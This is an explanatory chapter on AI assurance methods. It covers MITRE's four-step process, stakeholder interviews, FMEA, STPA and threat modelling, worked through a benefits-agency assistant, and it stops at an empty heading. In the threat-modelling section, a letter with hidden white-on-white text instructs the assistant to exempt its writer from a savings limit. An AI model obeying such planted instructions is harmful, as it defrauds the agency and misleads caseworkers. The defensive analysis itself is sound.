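# Reusable methods for AI assurance: finding, describing, ranking, evaluating and managing risks

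## What AI assurance is and how the four-step process works

AI assurance is the process of finding, assessing and managing an AI system's risks throughout its life, so that people have grounds for confidence in it. Those people may be managers deciding whether to buy the system, staff who will work with it, a regulator, or members of the public affected by its results. The system's developer or the organisation that deploys it can do this work. When people outside those teams do it, it is usually called third-party assurance. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British AI assurance market at more than 524 companies, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024.

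The term "assurance" was used in other fields before it was applied to AI. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces it to accountancy, where an outsider vouches for something so that others can rely on it. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) traces it to software assurance and quality assurance, where engineers try to make a product work as it should. Current usage includes both ideas, though their aims differ somewhat.

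Ward and colleagues work at the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres. MITRE also published *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), one of the fuller descriptions of how to do this work. It sets out a repeatable four-step process: discover assurance needs, characterise and prioritise risks, evaluate risks, and manage risks. An assurance need is a property, such as reliability or privacy, that somebody must show a system has in a given use. Most of the other terms come from safety engineering.

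### The vocabulary of risk

Ice on a front step is a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm, in this case a broken wrist. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. If one crossing in 1,000 ends in a fall and a household crosses the step 500 times in an icy winter, the likelihood is 0.001 per crossing or 0.5 per year, which is one fall every two winters on average. Both figures describe the same ice, so a likelihood has to be stated as per use or per year. Salt is a control. If it cuts the likelihood to one fall in 10,000 crossings, the household can expect a fall every twenty winters. A handrail is also a control, though it works partly by making a fall less severe. The risk that remains with both in place is the residual risk, and the household's risk tolerance is the level of risk it says it will accept.

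These definitions follow *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), who write from the US Defense Department, MITRE and Johns Hopkins University. They hold that nobody can make a system entirely free of risk, so people have to judge the residual risk. They define harm broadly, as unwanted effects on people, property, the environment, society or the purpose the system serves. An AI tool that injures nobody but fails at its job does harm in this sense. Robbins and colleagues also include failures that only make a system less effective, and regard this as a difference between AI assurance and the risk standards they build on.

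The same terms apply to an AI system. For example, a benefits agency might give its caseworkers an assistant that answers questions about the rules. When a caseworker types a question, the software finds passages in the agency's rulebook, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) drafts an answer. A repealed page left in the rulebook is a hazard. The harm is that a claimant does not receive money they are legally entitled to. A nightly check that removes repealed pages is a control, and the pages it misses account for some of the residual risk.

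Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that it does what its users need. The agency might require every answer to cite a rule in force. If testers sample 500 answers and all of them do so, the assistant has met that requirement, but it may still fail validation. A caseworker whose claimant moved house mid-month needs to know which of two rules applies, and an answer that cites the wrong one still meets the requirement.

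### Four definitions, and a case that divides them

Robbins and colleagues define AI assurance as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life cycle, so that the system works effectively and benefits its stakeholders.

Kapusta, who also co-wrote the MITRE paper, and colleagues distinguish the "AI assurance process" from assurance, its result. They define assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. They call a system "assured" when its relevant stakeholders have that confidence and have accepted the argument and evidence behind it.

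The UK government defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. In its introduction, measuring means gathering data, in words or numbers, on how the system functions. Evaluating means assessing the system's risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in a standard. Communicating means sharing the findings inside and outside the organisation through reports, dashboards or, eventually, certificates. The definition doesn't mention reducing risks, although the guidance expects assurance techniques to help with that.

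*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Carnegie Mellon University, explains assurance by contrasting it with auditing. In its account of accounting practice, an audit checks a firm's statements and records, while assurance also examines the processes that produced them. The paper draws three similar distinctions for AI. Assurance examines how people arrived at a system's outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves, which are the focus of an audit. It runs throughout the life cycle, while auditors mostly come in after deployment. It also involves working with stakeholders to fix problems, while audits tend to be punitive. An audit can still be a large part of assurance.

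Others use the terms more loosely, as Kim and colleagues admit. The UK government lists bias audits and compliance audits among its assurance techniques. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for "audits" that cover a company's governance and safety decisions and continue as its systems change, which is most of what the Carnegie Mellon group means by assurance. It is therefore more useful to ask what the assessors examined, when they did so and how much access they had than whether the work is called an audit or assurance.

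The definitions can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the benefits agency's own team interviews caseworkers, tests the assistant, fixes the problems it finds and monitors the system after launch, but tells nobody outside the agency. By MITRE's definition, the agency has done AI assurance. By the UK definition, it has done the communicating part only internally. By the Defense Department definition, the answer depends on who counts as a relevant stakeholder, since the agency's managers have grounds for confidence but a claimants' association does not. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that completing their process does not guarantee that every stakeholder will accept the system, because some may want more assurance than the process achieved. A system can therefore go through all four steps without being "assured" as Kapusta and colleagues define it.

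Two reviews of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, show how hard it is to give outsiders such grounds. Both came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a good deal of internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. About two weeks earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).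 Anthropic had the right to redact that review and removed nothing, but the review relied solely on the company's own risk report. These limitations don't show that Anthropic managed its risks badly, but they do mean that anyone judging a method of AI assurance has to check both whether it reduces risk and whether people who took no part in the work can tell.

### The four steps

Robbins and colleagues describe each step by the work it involves and what it adds to the assurance plan. This plan is a living document that records how an organisation assures a system and will continue to do so.

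| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Discover assurance needs | The problem to solve, the proposed system, its intended use and foreseeable misuse, known troubles of similar systems | A description of the system, its assurance needs with testable requirements, and the people, resources and dates for the work |
| Characterise and prioritise risks | The needs, details of the design, expert judgement, any early tests | Rough estimates of severity and likelihood, and a ranking that guides how thoroughly to test each risk |
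| Evaluate risks | The ranked risks, a test plan, the system or a prototype of it | Evidence on how severe and how likely the harms are, and a fuller risk assessment |
| Manage risks | The evaluated risks and the level of assurance that the organisation will accept | Controls, a record of the residual risk, and arrangements for monitoring, changes and incidents |

The first step resembles hazard identification in other fields but puts more weight on discovery, because engineers understand the risks of AI less well than those of, for example, factory machinery. MITRE provides two aids for this step. The first is a map of 66 specific assurance needs in 11 categories, which Ward and colleagues condensed from about 50 existing frameworks and reports, reasoning that a need nobody addresses can become a risk. The second is an interview script. *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (Ward, Stanley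 and colleagues, 2024) contains the script and a template for reporting the results to the people who measure and mitigate the risks. At the end of the interview, stakeholders rate the severity and likelihood of what might go wrong, so in practice the script overlaps with the second step. At the benefits agency, the interviews might reveal a need for answers that reflect the rules in force and a need for privacy, since caseworkers will paste claimants' details into their questions.

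In the second step the agency estimates risks, mostly from judgement. If caseworkers ask 1,000 questions a working day and the agency's experts guess that one answer in 500 will rest on a repealed rule, the agency would expect two such answers a day. How this risk ranks depends on the agency's mission, which Robbins and colleagues stress more at this step than conventional risk management does. An error that stops a payment should therefore rank well above clumsy wording, even if the clumsy wording is far more common.

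In the third step, testers replace guesses with evidence. Before a system goes into full operation, they should test each component alone, then the assembled system, then the system with users and in working conditions. How rigorous the tests need to be depends on their purpose. Early in development, showing a paper mock-up to a few caseworkers to see what goes wrong may be enough. If the agency tests the assistant properly and finds that one answer in 100 relies on a repealed rule, the experts' estimate was off by a factor of five, and the assistant would give ten such answers a day.

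Managing a risk can mean avoiding, sharing, transferring or mitigating it. The agency could avoid this one by having the assistant decline questions about recently changed rules. It chooses the nightly check instead, tests again, and finds one bad answer in 1,000, or one a day. Robbins and colleagues require this second measurement because decision-makers will be accepting the residual risk. Caseworkers will catch some of those answers before they hurt a claimant, but the agency still has to find out how many.

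MITRE wants teams to complete the four steps before deployment and repeat them until the system reaches the desired level of assurance. One reason to repeat them is that controls change the system. In MITRE's pilot with a hospital robot, the parts added to address the first hazards introduced new ways to fail, and the team listed 58 risks in a second pass over the completed robot. Another reason is that nobody can yet fully list the ways AI components interact with other software and their surroundings, so each round may uncover something the last one missed. After deployment, the team may have to start again if the model is updated or a new group begins using the system.

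An investigator may also stop after any step. Robbins and colleagues concluded this from their pilots, where the report from the first step, a short description of the system and its main assurance needs, was useful by itself. The benefits agency might learn from its interviews that no one is responsible for updating the rulebook, and could fix that before paying for any tests. But if the agency had stopped after the second step, it would have kept its mistaken estimate of two bad answers a day.

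### Why assurance has to be for a use

Robbins and colleagues write that trying to assure AI in a general sense is "not particularly useful, or even feasible". Most of their case follows from the terms defined above. If a language model gets one rule in 100 wrong, we know its error rate, but we cannot state its risk until we know how its answers are used. In a pub quiz, a wrong answer leads to an argument. At the benefits agency, it could leave a family without the month's rent, depending on whether the caseworker checks the answer and how soon the claimant can appeal. Both are facts about the agency, not the model, and many of the available controls, such as staff training and limits on access to data, also belong to the organisation.

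MITRE had earlier applied the same thinking to law, arguing in *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) that regulation should account for the context of use and work through each sector's existing regulators. The UK government takes a similar approach. Because risk depends on context, a finding holds only for the use that the assessors examined. If the agency opened its assistant to claimants, who cannot spot a wrong answer the way a trained caseworker might, the earlier estimates would no longer apply.

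Many organisations now build on the same few general-purpose models. Some hazards, such as unreliable behaviour or a possible tendency to pursue the wrong goal, are present wherever a model is used. Fixing a problem in the model benefits every product built on it. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company building on such a model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has been audited too. They also point out that a model can do harm without reaching an outside customer, for instance while its developer uses it internally, and no customer's assessment would catch that harm.

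Robbins and colleagues anticipate part of this. They allow that the general risks of a general-purpose model "may already be well understood" while its risks in a particular mission are not. The first claim looks optimistic for the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues observe that people understand the newest systems least because they are new, and that outsiders can see little of how companies build, test and safeguard them. The UK government reports that assurance firms name lack of access to information as a barrier. The benefits agency can test its assistant's answers all year without learning how the supplier trained the model or which unfavourable test results the supplier withheld.

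The reply does show that assurance should not wait until somebody has a use in mind, but not that anyone can assure a model for all uses at once. Brundage and colleagues do not argue that anyone can, and they call for assessments of particular sectors and deployments in addition to their audits. The same hazard can be present wherever a model is used, but its severity and likelihood have to be assessed for each deployment. An audit could measure how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a document. The agency would still have to find out who could slip such a document into its rulebook, and what a caseworker would do with the model's answer. It would also need to know which version of the model the auditors examined, since Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

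## Finding assurance needs through structured interviews

Because an assessment holds only for a particular use, assessors first have to learn what that use is. The people who commission or run a system usually know most about it, so MITRE begins by interviewing them. These interviews produce a list of assurance needs, which testers can later turn into things to measure.

### What counts as a need

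The benefits agency has an assurance need for answers that reflect the rules in force. A requirement states how often answers must rest on a current rule, for instance in at least 495 of 500 randomly sampled answers. Robbins and colleagues want the assurance plan to give the reasons for both the need and the requirement. The hazard, a repealed page left in the rulebook, is one way the need could go unmet. Another is a new rule that nobody has uploaded.

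Almost everyone agrees that a public agency should be fair, but agreeing on this general principle doesn't commit anyone to a specific test. Fairness becomes an assurance need once somebody can name who might lose out and how. For example, self-employed claimants often face more complicated rules than employees do, so the agency might need the assistant to answer questions about both groups equally well.

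Frameworks don't always keep these ideas separate. When NIST, the US standards agency, drafted its framework for managing AI risk, MITRE asked it to clarify the distinction between risks and characteristics. Robbins and colleagues found in their pilots that one unmet need can lead to several harms, and that one harm can result from several unmet needs. For example, a claimant may receive too little money because the assistant gave a wrong answer and the caseworker had stopped checking.

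An assurance need does not have to concern safety in the usual sense. MITRE's hospital robot used a camera to take patients' vital signs, and the team decided that one need was for patients and clinicians to accept it. A robot that wasted their time would have failed to meet that need even if it never hurt anyone.

### UNDERSTAND: describing the system

*Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes an interview that any responsible person should be able to run with little background. The interviewee is whoever brings the system to MITRE's laboratory, usually its owner. Beforehand, the owner answers a short questionnaire and sends any slides or papers that describe the project. The interview takes two sessions of two to three hours on separate days, so the interviewers have time to review their notes in between.

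Suppose the benefits agency starts with a few offices, whose caseworkers will ask the assistant 40,000 questions a year. That is about 160 each working day, compared with the 1,000 expected once every office has it. The interviewers meet the project manager and work through the eight steps of the first phase, UNDERSTAND.

| Step | What the interviewer asks about | The manager's answer |
|---|---|---|
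| Mission problem | What the system should achieve, leaving aside how | Caseworkers take too long to find the right rule and sometimes apply the wrong one |
| Sector | One of 16 options | Social protections |
| Application area | One of six options, with a short description | Natural language processing: answering questions from documents |
| Maturity | Early development, late development or deployed | Late development |
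| Workflow | The main steps, in order | A caseworker types a question; software finds passages in the rulebook; a language model drafts an answer with a citation; the caseworker decides the claim |
| Algorithm type | One or more of six options, with a short description | Other: a language model combined with document search |
| Human touchpoints | Where people take part in the work, oversee it or have no role | Caseworkers ask questions and judge the answers; policy staff update the rulebook |
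| Expected effects | What will happen if everything goes right | Faster decisions and fewer errors, after some staff training |

The interviewers use the answers about sector, application area and algorithm type mainly to look for similar systems. These categories are coarse. The list of algorithms comes from a 2022 MITRE report and has no entry for language models, so the manager has to write one in.

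The workflow and human touchpoint steps are more likely to reveal an assurance need. After each one, the interviewer repeats the answer, in the owner's words where possible, and asks whether it is right. When the manager hears "policy staff update the rulebook", she may realise that she can't say which policy staff do this.

### IDENTIFY: asking what worries the owner

In the second phase, the interviewer asks about the owner's concerns without showing a list of possible ones. The owner first names the concerns that matter most now, then those the team has already dealt with. The owner then describes problems that might arise after launch, as more people use the system or conditions drift from what the team expected. Finally, the interviewer asks for any other concerns. The interviewer asks about resolved concerns because an owner who thinks a problem is solved may not mention it otherwise,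 and the problem can return as the project grows.

The interviewer also asks why the owner has each concern and records the reason under one of seven headings. The owner may have seen the problem firsthand ("observed"), learned of it from a review of an earlier incident ("lesson learned") or assumed it from general experience ("inferred"). Otherwise, the concern may come from written policy, a superior whose reasons the owner may not know ("authority"), common practice ("tradition") or other people's research.

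These reasons clearly differ in weight, although Ward and colleagues do not rank them. If a need rests on authority alone, someone should ask the authority about it. A need that rests on tradition may have made sense only for the system being replaced. If every need on the agency's list is an inference, nobody has yet looked for direct evidence.

The manager worries most about out-of-date answers, because in a trial she saw one that cited a repealed page (observed). The agency's data-protection rules also require her to keep claimants' details confidential (policy). She considers access by outsiders a resolved concern because the assistant sits behind the staff login, but the concern would reopen if the agency gave access to advice charities.

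When the interviewer asks about the future, the manager thinks of new recruits, who will never have worked without the assistant and may accept whatever it produces (inferred). At the end she remembers that an earlier system crashed on the morning the annual rates changed, just when caseworkers needed it most (lesson learned).

### The AI Assurance Landscape

The interviewer introduces the taxonomy only at this point. It is a chart of 66 needs, described in *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024). Its 11 categories are Integrity-Enabled (technical and scientific soundness), Effective, Secure, Governable, Safe, Accountable, Private, Interpretable, Equitable, Human-Empowered and Civil (social norms and the public good).

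MITRE built the chart because organisations use different words for the same concern and the same word for different concerns. One well-known review of AI principles, for example, groups safety and security under a single theme, while NIST pairs security with resilience and lists safety separately. An agency using one scheme and a supplier using the other could easily misunderstand each other.

Ward and colleagues picked the ten most comprehensive of the frameworks and reports they reviewed. They started with two of these, separating ideas that had been lumped together and merging those that differed only in name. They then added what they found in the other eight. They checked their definitions against published standards and academic work, grouped the needs into categories, and tested the result with experts and with people who had systems to assure. Finally, they sampled the remaining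 frameworks at random until nothing more needed changing.

The definitions distinguish between three terms that people often use interchangeably. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time under expected conditions. A robust system keeps performing when conditions vary, and a resilient one withstands a disturbance and returns to normal. The assistant could be reliable in an ordinary month but not robust, if its answers got worse whenever caseworkers typed in abbreviations. It would not be resilient if one corrupted upload to the rulebook stopped it working for a week.

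The difference between "explainable" and "justifiable" matters even more for a tool of this kind. An explainable system can show how it arrived at an output. A justifiable one can give an adequate reason for the output, whether or not that reason played a part in producing it. When the assistant cites a rule that supports its answer, the citation justifies the answer but doesn't explain it, since the language model might have written the same answer without the rule in its input.

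When a term appears in more than one category, Ward and colleagues give it a general definition and a qualifier for each category. "Reliable" under Integrity-Enabled means that processes are repeatable and results reproducible. Under Effective it means that the system consistently performs as expected, and under Safe that it consistently keeps the potential for harm low. "Transparent" appears in seven categories because different people need different information. A claimant may want to know what the agency does with her data (Private), while an outside inspector needs enough information to judge how well the agency oversees the assistant (Governable).

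There are therefore 66 positions on the chart but only about 50 different terms, so readers would learn little about a team's thoroughness from a report that it had "covered 40 of 66 needs". The list has also been changing, and the report template that accompanies the interview gives 71 specific needs.

### DISCOVER: looking for needs the owner missed

The third phase starts with the owner translating each concern into the terms on the chart, using the glossary. The manager's worry about old rules goes under "Accurate", and also under data integrity and quality because the fault lies partly in the rulebook. Robbins and colleagues found that stakeholders, developers and assurance specialists often use different terms and have different priorities, so this step can expose a disagreement before anyone designs a test around it.

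Next, the interviewer presents up to three similar past cases, one at a time, and asks whether the needs found there apply here too. Ward and colleagues chose this limit to avoid overloading the owner. They point out that differences can be as informative as similarities, since they show what is specific to the new system. When they published the protocol, the planned repository of past cases did not yet exist. Until it holds more than 25 cases, interviewers have to rely on their own experience and simple matching by category.

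For the benefits agency, the obvious example to show would be a policy search tool that MITRE assessed in one of its pilots. Another useful prompt is a pilot whose designers had not properly captured specialists' knowledge of the field, which limited the validity of the system's outputs. The interviewer could ask whether experienced caseworkers helped decide what a good answer looks like.

Public records of harm could make up for some of the missing cases. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool called Farsight, which retrieves reports of incidents related to the prompt a designer is writing for an AI application. Another tool, BLIP, extracts and sorts the undesirable consequences of technology described in online articles. The owner can look up a reported incident, which is an advantage over relying on an interviewer's memory. Incident reports are less likely to help with failures that nobody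 noticed. For example, a claimant who receives £30 a month too little may never find out.

Finally, the interviewer goes through the 11 categories one by one, asking whether any needs they haven't yet discussed are a concern. If none are, the interviewer asks whether any are at least relevant. The manager has nothing to add until they reach Accountable, which includes traceability and "Support Feedback & Redress", meaning that people affected by a system can challenge its results and have mistakes corrected.

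She knows that claimants can appeal against a decision, but the assistant keeps no record linking its answers to claims. If the agency discovered in June that a page repealed in April was still in the rulebook, it could delete the page but not find the claimants whose cases had been decided using it. Nobody had raised this because everyone involved had been thinking about how to prevent wrong answers.

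The agency now has five needs.

| Need | Place on the chart | How it came up | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers reflect the rules in force | Accurate (Effective); data integrity and quality (Integrity-Enabled) | Current concern | Observed |
| Claimants' details stay confidential | Confidentiality (Private) | Current concern | Policy |
| Caseworkers go on judging answers for themselves | Human judgement (Human-Empowered) | Future concern | Inferred |
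| The assistant works on the days when rules change | Availability (Secure) | Remaining concern | Lesson learned |
| The agency can find and correct claims affected by a wrong answer | Traceable; feedback and redress (Accountable) | Questions on each category | Inferred |

The new need conflicts with an earlier one because, to trace affected claims, the agency has to store questions and answers alongside claimants' identities, which creates another set of personal data to protect. Robbins and colleagues want this first step to bring out such trade-offs, and finding one now is much cheaper than finding it after the supplier has built the system without a log. With fewer than ten needs, the manager can take all of them into PRIORITIZE, the protocol's final phase, where she rates the risks.

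### What the interview can miss

An interviewer can learn only what the owner knows and is willing to reveal. *What Stakeholders Will or Won't Say*, a study of interviews about the requirements for new systems, notes that people volunteer information on some topics but may not mention others until asked. It maps how likely interviewees are to raise each topic unprompted, so that engineers can prepare questions about the less likely ones. The study supports MITRE's decision to follow open questions with specific ones. However, the Landscape doesn't show how likely owners are to mention each need, so the interviewer has to spend as much time on needs they nearly always mention as on those they tend to leave out.

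Direct questions help more when people have forgotten something than when they are reluctant to discuss it. The manager may know that the supplier's demonstration went badly and prefer not to talk about it. The interviewer can look for gaps in the project documents, ask for reasons and question assumptions, but repeating an answer back only confirms that the interviewer has understood it.

One advantage of MITRE's arrangement is that the owner has come for help and so has some reason to be frank. That reason is weaker if a regulator or prospective customer runs the same interview. Even at MITRE, the final report is meant to go into the shared repository, where other clients might learn of it. Ward and colleagues let the owner say what to withhold, which may encourage candour in the interview but leave everyone else with a less complete record.

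Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, note that interviews of this kind also depend heavily on skilled analysts and are prone to bias and misunderstanding. They built a chatbot to conduct the interviews and tested it in 33 simulated ones, where it made about as many errors as human interviewers and drew out a large portion of the requirements. This result gives some support to an idea MITRE has considered, a future version of its protocol that needs less help from an interviewer. But simulated interviewees don't risk their careers by answering candidly, so the experiment shows little about how to get people to admit things.

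A more serious gap is that the people affected by the system may not take part in the interview. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) lists unidentified stakeholders among the known difficulties of such interviews. MITRE's protocol centres on one owner, whom the invitation email encourages to bring others who can speak about the project's concerns. The Landscape includes needs such as "Participatory" and "Inclusive", which may prompt the owner to consider who is missing. During PRIORITIZE, the interviewer also asks whether end users might have different concerns once the system is running. These steps all rely on the owner to decide whom to invite or to guess what absent people would say.

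The assistant's end users are caseworkers, and it affects claimants indirectly. The manager could invite two caseworkers and an adviser from a claimants' charity. The adviser might know something the manager would not, that many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, so a low number of appeals would be poor evidence that the answers were right. Kim and colleagues go further than MITRE by including an interview protocol for each stakeholder.

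Software offers a cheaper substitute. *RiskLens* describes AHA!, which uses language models to generate examples of how a system's failures could harm different groups. AHA! could have suggested the problem of untraceable claims to the manager in minutes, but she could not have learned from it how often the agency's claimants give up on appeals unless somebody had already written that down. Korn and colleagues think their chatbot is most promising for interviewing large numbers of stakeholders, which would at least involve asking real people.

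A taxonomy can prompt recall, but it can also narrow attention. Someone who has just been shown 11 categories may treat them as the full range of possible problems. To guard against this, Ward and colleagues have owners speak freely before seeing the chart, and ask at the end whether any need falls outside it. If one does, the team notes it for the next revision. This order seems sensible, but the last question comes after owners have gone through all the categories, when a tired owner is most likely to say no. Ward and colleagues report no comparison between interviews with and without the chart, so we don't know how many needs it uncovers or how many it leads owners to overlook.

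There is better evidence that taxonomies have gaps. *The AI risk repository* (2024) tested a draft taxonomy by using it to classify another 100 risks. This led to rewording categories written with language models in mind and adding subcategories for risks that had no place, including infringements of the welfare and rights of AI systems. MITRE's check on its Landscape was narrower. The team sampled frameworks until further ones changed nothing, which suggests that the chart covers what such documents contained in early to mid-2023, when the team gathered them. The check would not have revealed a harm that all those frameworks had overlooked, and the owner would have to think of it unaided.

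## Finding hazards by analysing the system and its failures

Analysts can also look for hazards without relying on an owner's memory, by working through the system's design, attacking a working version of it, or reading reports of what went wrong with similar systems. Several of these methods come from engineers who worked on aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. Robbins and colleagues suggest combining such methods when a team looks for assurance needs.

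### Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and asks how each could fail. For every failure, it records the effect, the cause and anything that would reveal the problem. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number", which helps the team decide what to fix first.

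Before scoring, part of an FMEA of the benefits assistant might look like this.

| Part | How it could fail | What follows | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | A repealed page stays in it | The answer rests on a rule no longer in force | A caseworker remembers that the rule changed |
| Document search | It finds the rule for couples when the claimant lives alone | The answer gives the wrong amount | A caseworker opens the cited page |
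| Language model | It leaves out an exception | The agency refuses somebody who qualifies | A caseworker reads the whole rule |
| Citation link | It opens the wrong page | Nobody can check the answer | A caseworker clicks on it |

This works well for a link or a search index, whose functions somebody has written down, but it is harder for the language model. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains that AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour and reach their results in ways people can't easily inspect. Because both problems make hazard analysis very difficult, the report recommends examining the whole system before the AI component. A team can think of ways the model might go wrong but has no design document from which to derive a full list.

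The last column of the table shows a different problem, which is that the agency relies on caseworkers to notice every failure. The experts guess that one answer in 500 will rest on a repealed rule. The first offices ask 40,000 questions a year, so they would get 80 such answers. If caseworkers catch 90% of them, eight would affect a claim. If the supplier then halves the error rate, caseworkers may find the assistant so reliable that they mostly stop opening the cited pages. If they catch only 20% of the errors as a result, 32 of the 40 wrong answers a year would affect a claim, four times as many as before the assistant improved.

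An FMEA of the parts would miss this hazard, since every part works at least as well as before. A team that listed the steps of the caseworker's job might find it, because checking the answer is a step that the caseworker can skip. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) reports a hazard of this kind in software that plans radiotherapy. The highest-scoring failure was a user skipping the manual check because they believed the software had already done it. It scored 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 9 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 360. The agency's team could likewise write "trusts the assistant too much" under causes, but the method would not prompt them to connect that trust with improvements to another part.

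### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with such connections directly. Leveson (2026) explains the reasoning behind the method, which she developed at MIT, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. She treats safety as a control problem and the failure of a part as only one way to lose control.

Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. As operators restarted a reactor, an automatic system closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out. The system worked as designed, but it also trapped gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst. The operators had kept adding heat because everyone believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid they were warming. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests.

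An STPA has four steps. The analysts first agree with stakeholders on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the agency, one loss is a claimant going without money they are entitled to, and one hazard is a caseworker relying on a wrong answer. The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. Policy staff control the rulebook, caseworkers decide claims, and managers set how many claims to decide each day. Appeals provide feedback on mistakes.

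In the third step, the analysts go through each control action and ask when it would be unsafe.

| How an action becomes unsafe | Example at the agency |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | Policy staff leave a repealed page in the rulebook |
| Somebody takes it in the wrong circumstances | A caseworker refuses a claim because of a wrong answer |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Policy staff upload the new rates a day after they take effect |
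| It stops too soon or goes on too long | A caseworker starts reading the cited rule but stops before the exceptions |

The fourth step is to work out why someone would act this way. Leveson looks at what controllers believe about the process and at the feedback that keeps those beliefs accurate. A caseworker who has seen 200 good answers in a row reasonably believes the next one will be good. With few appeals and no record linking answers to claims, the caseworker rarely hears about a mistake. If managers raise the daily target because answers arrive faster, caseworkers have less time to check them. The analysts have found the hazard that the FMEA of the parts missed, and two reasons to expect it to get worse.

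However, the diagram limits what they can find. If they leave out the supplier, they won't ask what happens when the supplier changes the language model overnight. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) includes this kind of change, treating data scientists who modify a model as controllers whose actions can be unsafe. STPA also doesn't estimate likelihood, so the agency would still need an estimate before it could rank the results.

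### Comparing FMEA and STPA

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to a product that generates images from text. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who developed, evaluated or managed such models. They then analysed how the training data is prepared, how the model is combined with content filters, and how a film-maker uses the product. For these three stages, the FMEAs produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes, and the STPAs produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions.

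Both lists add up to 47, but this is weak evidence about which method is more thorough, because the same lead author carried out all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and nobody had a list of the product's real hazards to compare them with. With both methods, the team noticed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English ones, which often come from marginalised groups. Only the STPA led them to problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team telling the product team too late what to filter.

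Rismani, Shelby and colleagues had earlier interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). Participants thought that FMEA gave no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. They liked STPA's attention to stakeholders but expected it to require more training and more cooperation between teams. They wanted evidence that it worked before adopting it. They also doubted that either method would suit a general-purpose model with no defined use. These were first impressions, mostly from hour-long interviews.

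Leveson describes a stronger test, which compared STPA with a different method in a different industry. Before a fertiliser plant opened, experts carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team asks what would happen if flows, pressures and other conditions departed from the design. They listed 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply when one unit shut down, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team of experts, who knew nothing of the fire, later applied STPA to the same design. Both teams found ordinary physical failures such as blocked valves, and the researchers concluded that the HAZOP had left important gaps. But they had chosen a plant where the HAZOP was already known to have missed something. A fairer comparison would include plants where a HAZOP had prevented a fire.

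### Threat modelling and exploratory red teaming

In threat modelling, analysts assume that somebody wants to misuse the system. They list what needs protecting, draw how data moves, and mark each point where data enters from a less trusted source. At each point, they ask what an attacker could do. Many use Microsoft's STRIDE checklist, which covers spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

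A diagram of the data would show that outsiders' text enters the system when caseworkers paste claimants' letters into their questions. The agency's manager had considered access by outsiders a resolved concern because only staff can log in. But anyone who can mail a letter could include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to treat the writer as exempt from the savings limit.

Threat modelling is less useful for harms that nobody intends, such as caseworkers gradually losing the habit of checking. It also depends on analysts knowing what attackers can do, which changes quickly for language models. Leveson argues that STPA can cover deliberate causes too, because analysts look for every scenario that could lead to a loss, whether or not anyone intends it.

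Exploratory red teaming needs a system that testers can attack. They work without a fixed script, trying to make it misbehave and following up anything that surprises them. At this stage they are looking for attacks worth measuring, and they later measure how often those attacks succeed. At the agency, a tester might paste in the doctored letter, then ask about a rule that changes at midnight, then repeat the question in the abbreviations caseworkers use. If the system answers the abbreviated question with last year's rate, the tester tries other abbreviations until the pattern is clear. The team then writes down the hazard and the harm it could cause, because a hazard analysis needs more than a collection of strange answers.

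Red teamers can discover behaviour that appears in no design document, so their work complements FMEA. But they find only what they think to try, and a session lasts hours or days. They are likely to miss hazards that develop slowly, such as caseworkers ceasing to check answers, which may take months. Testers are also unlikely to become complacent in this way themselves, because their job is to find mistakes.

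### Searching incident records

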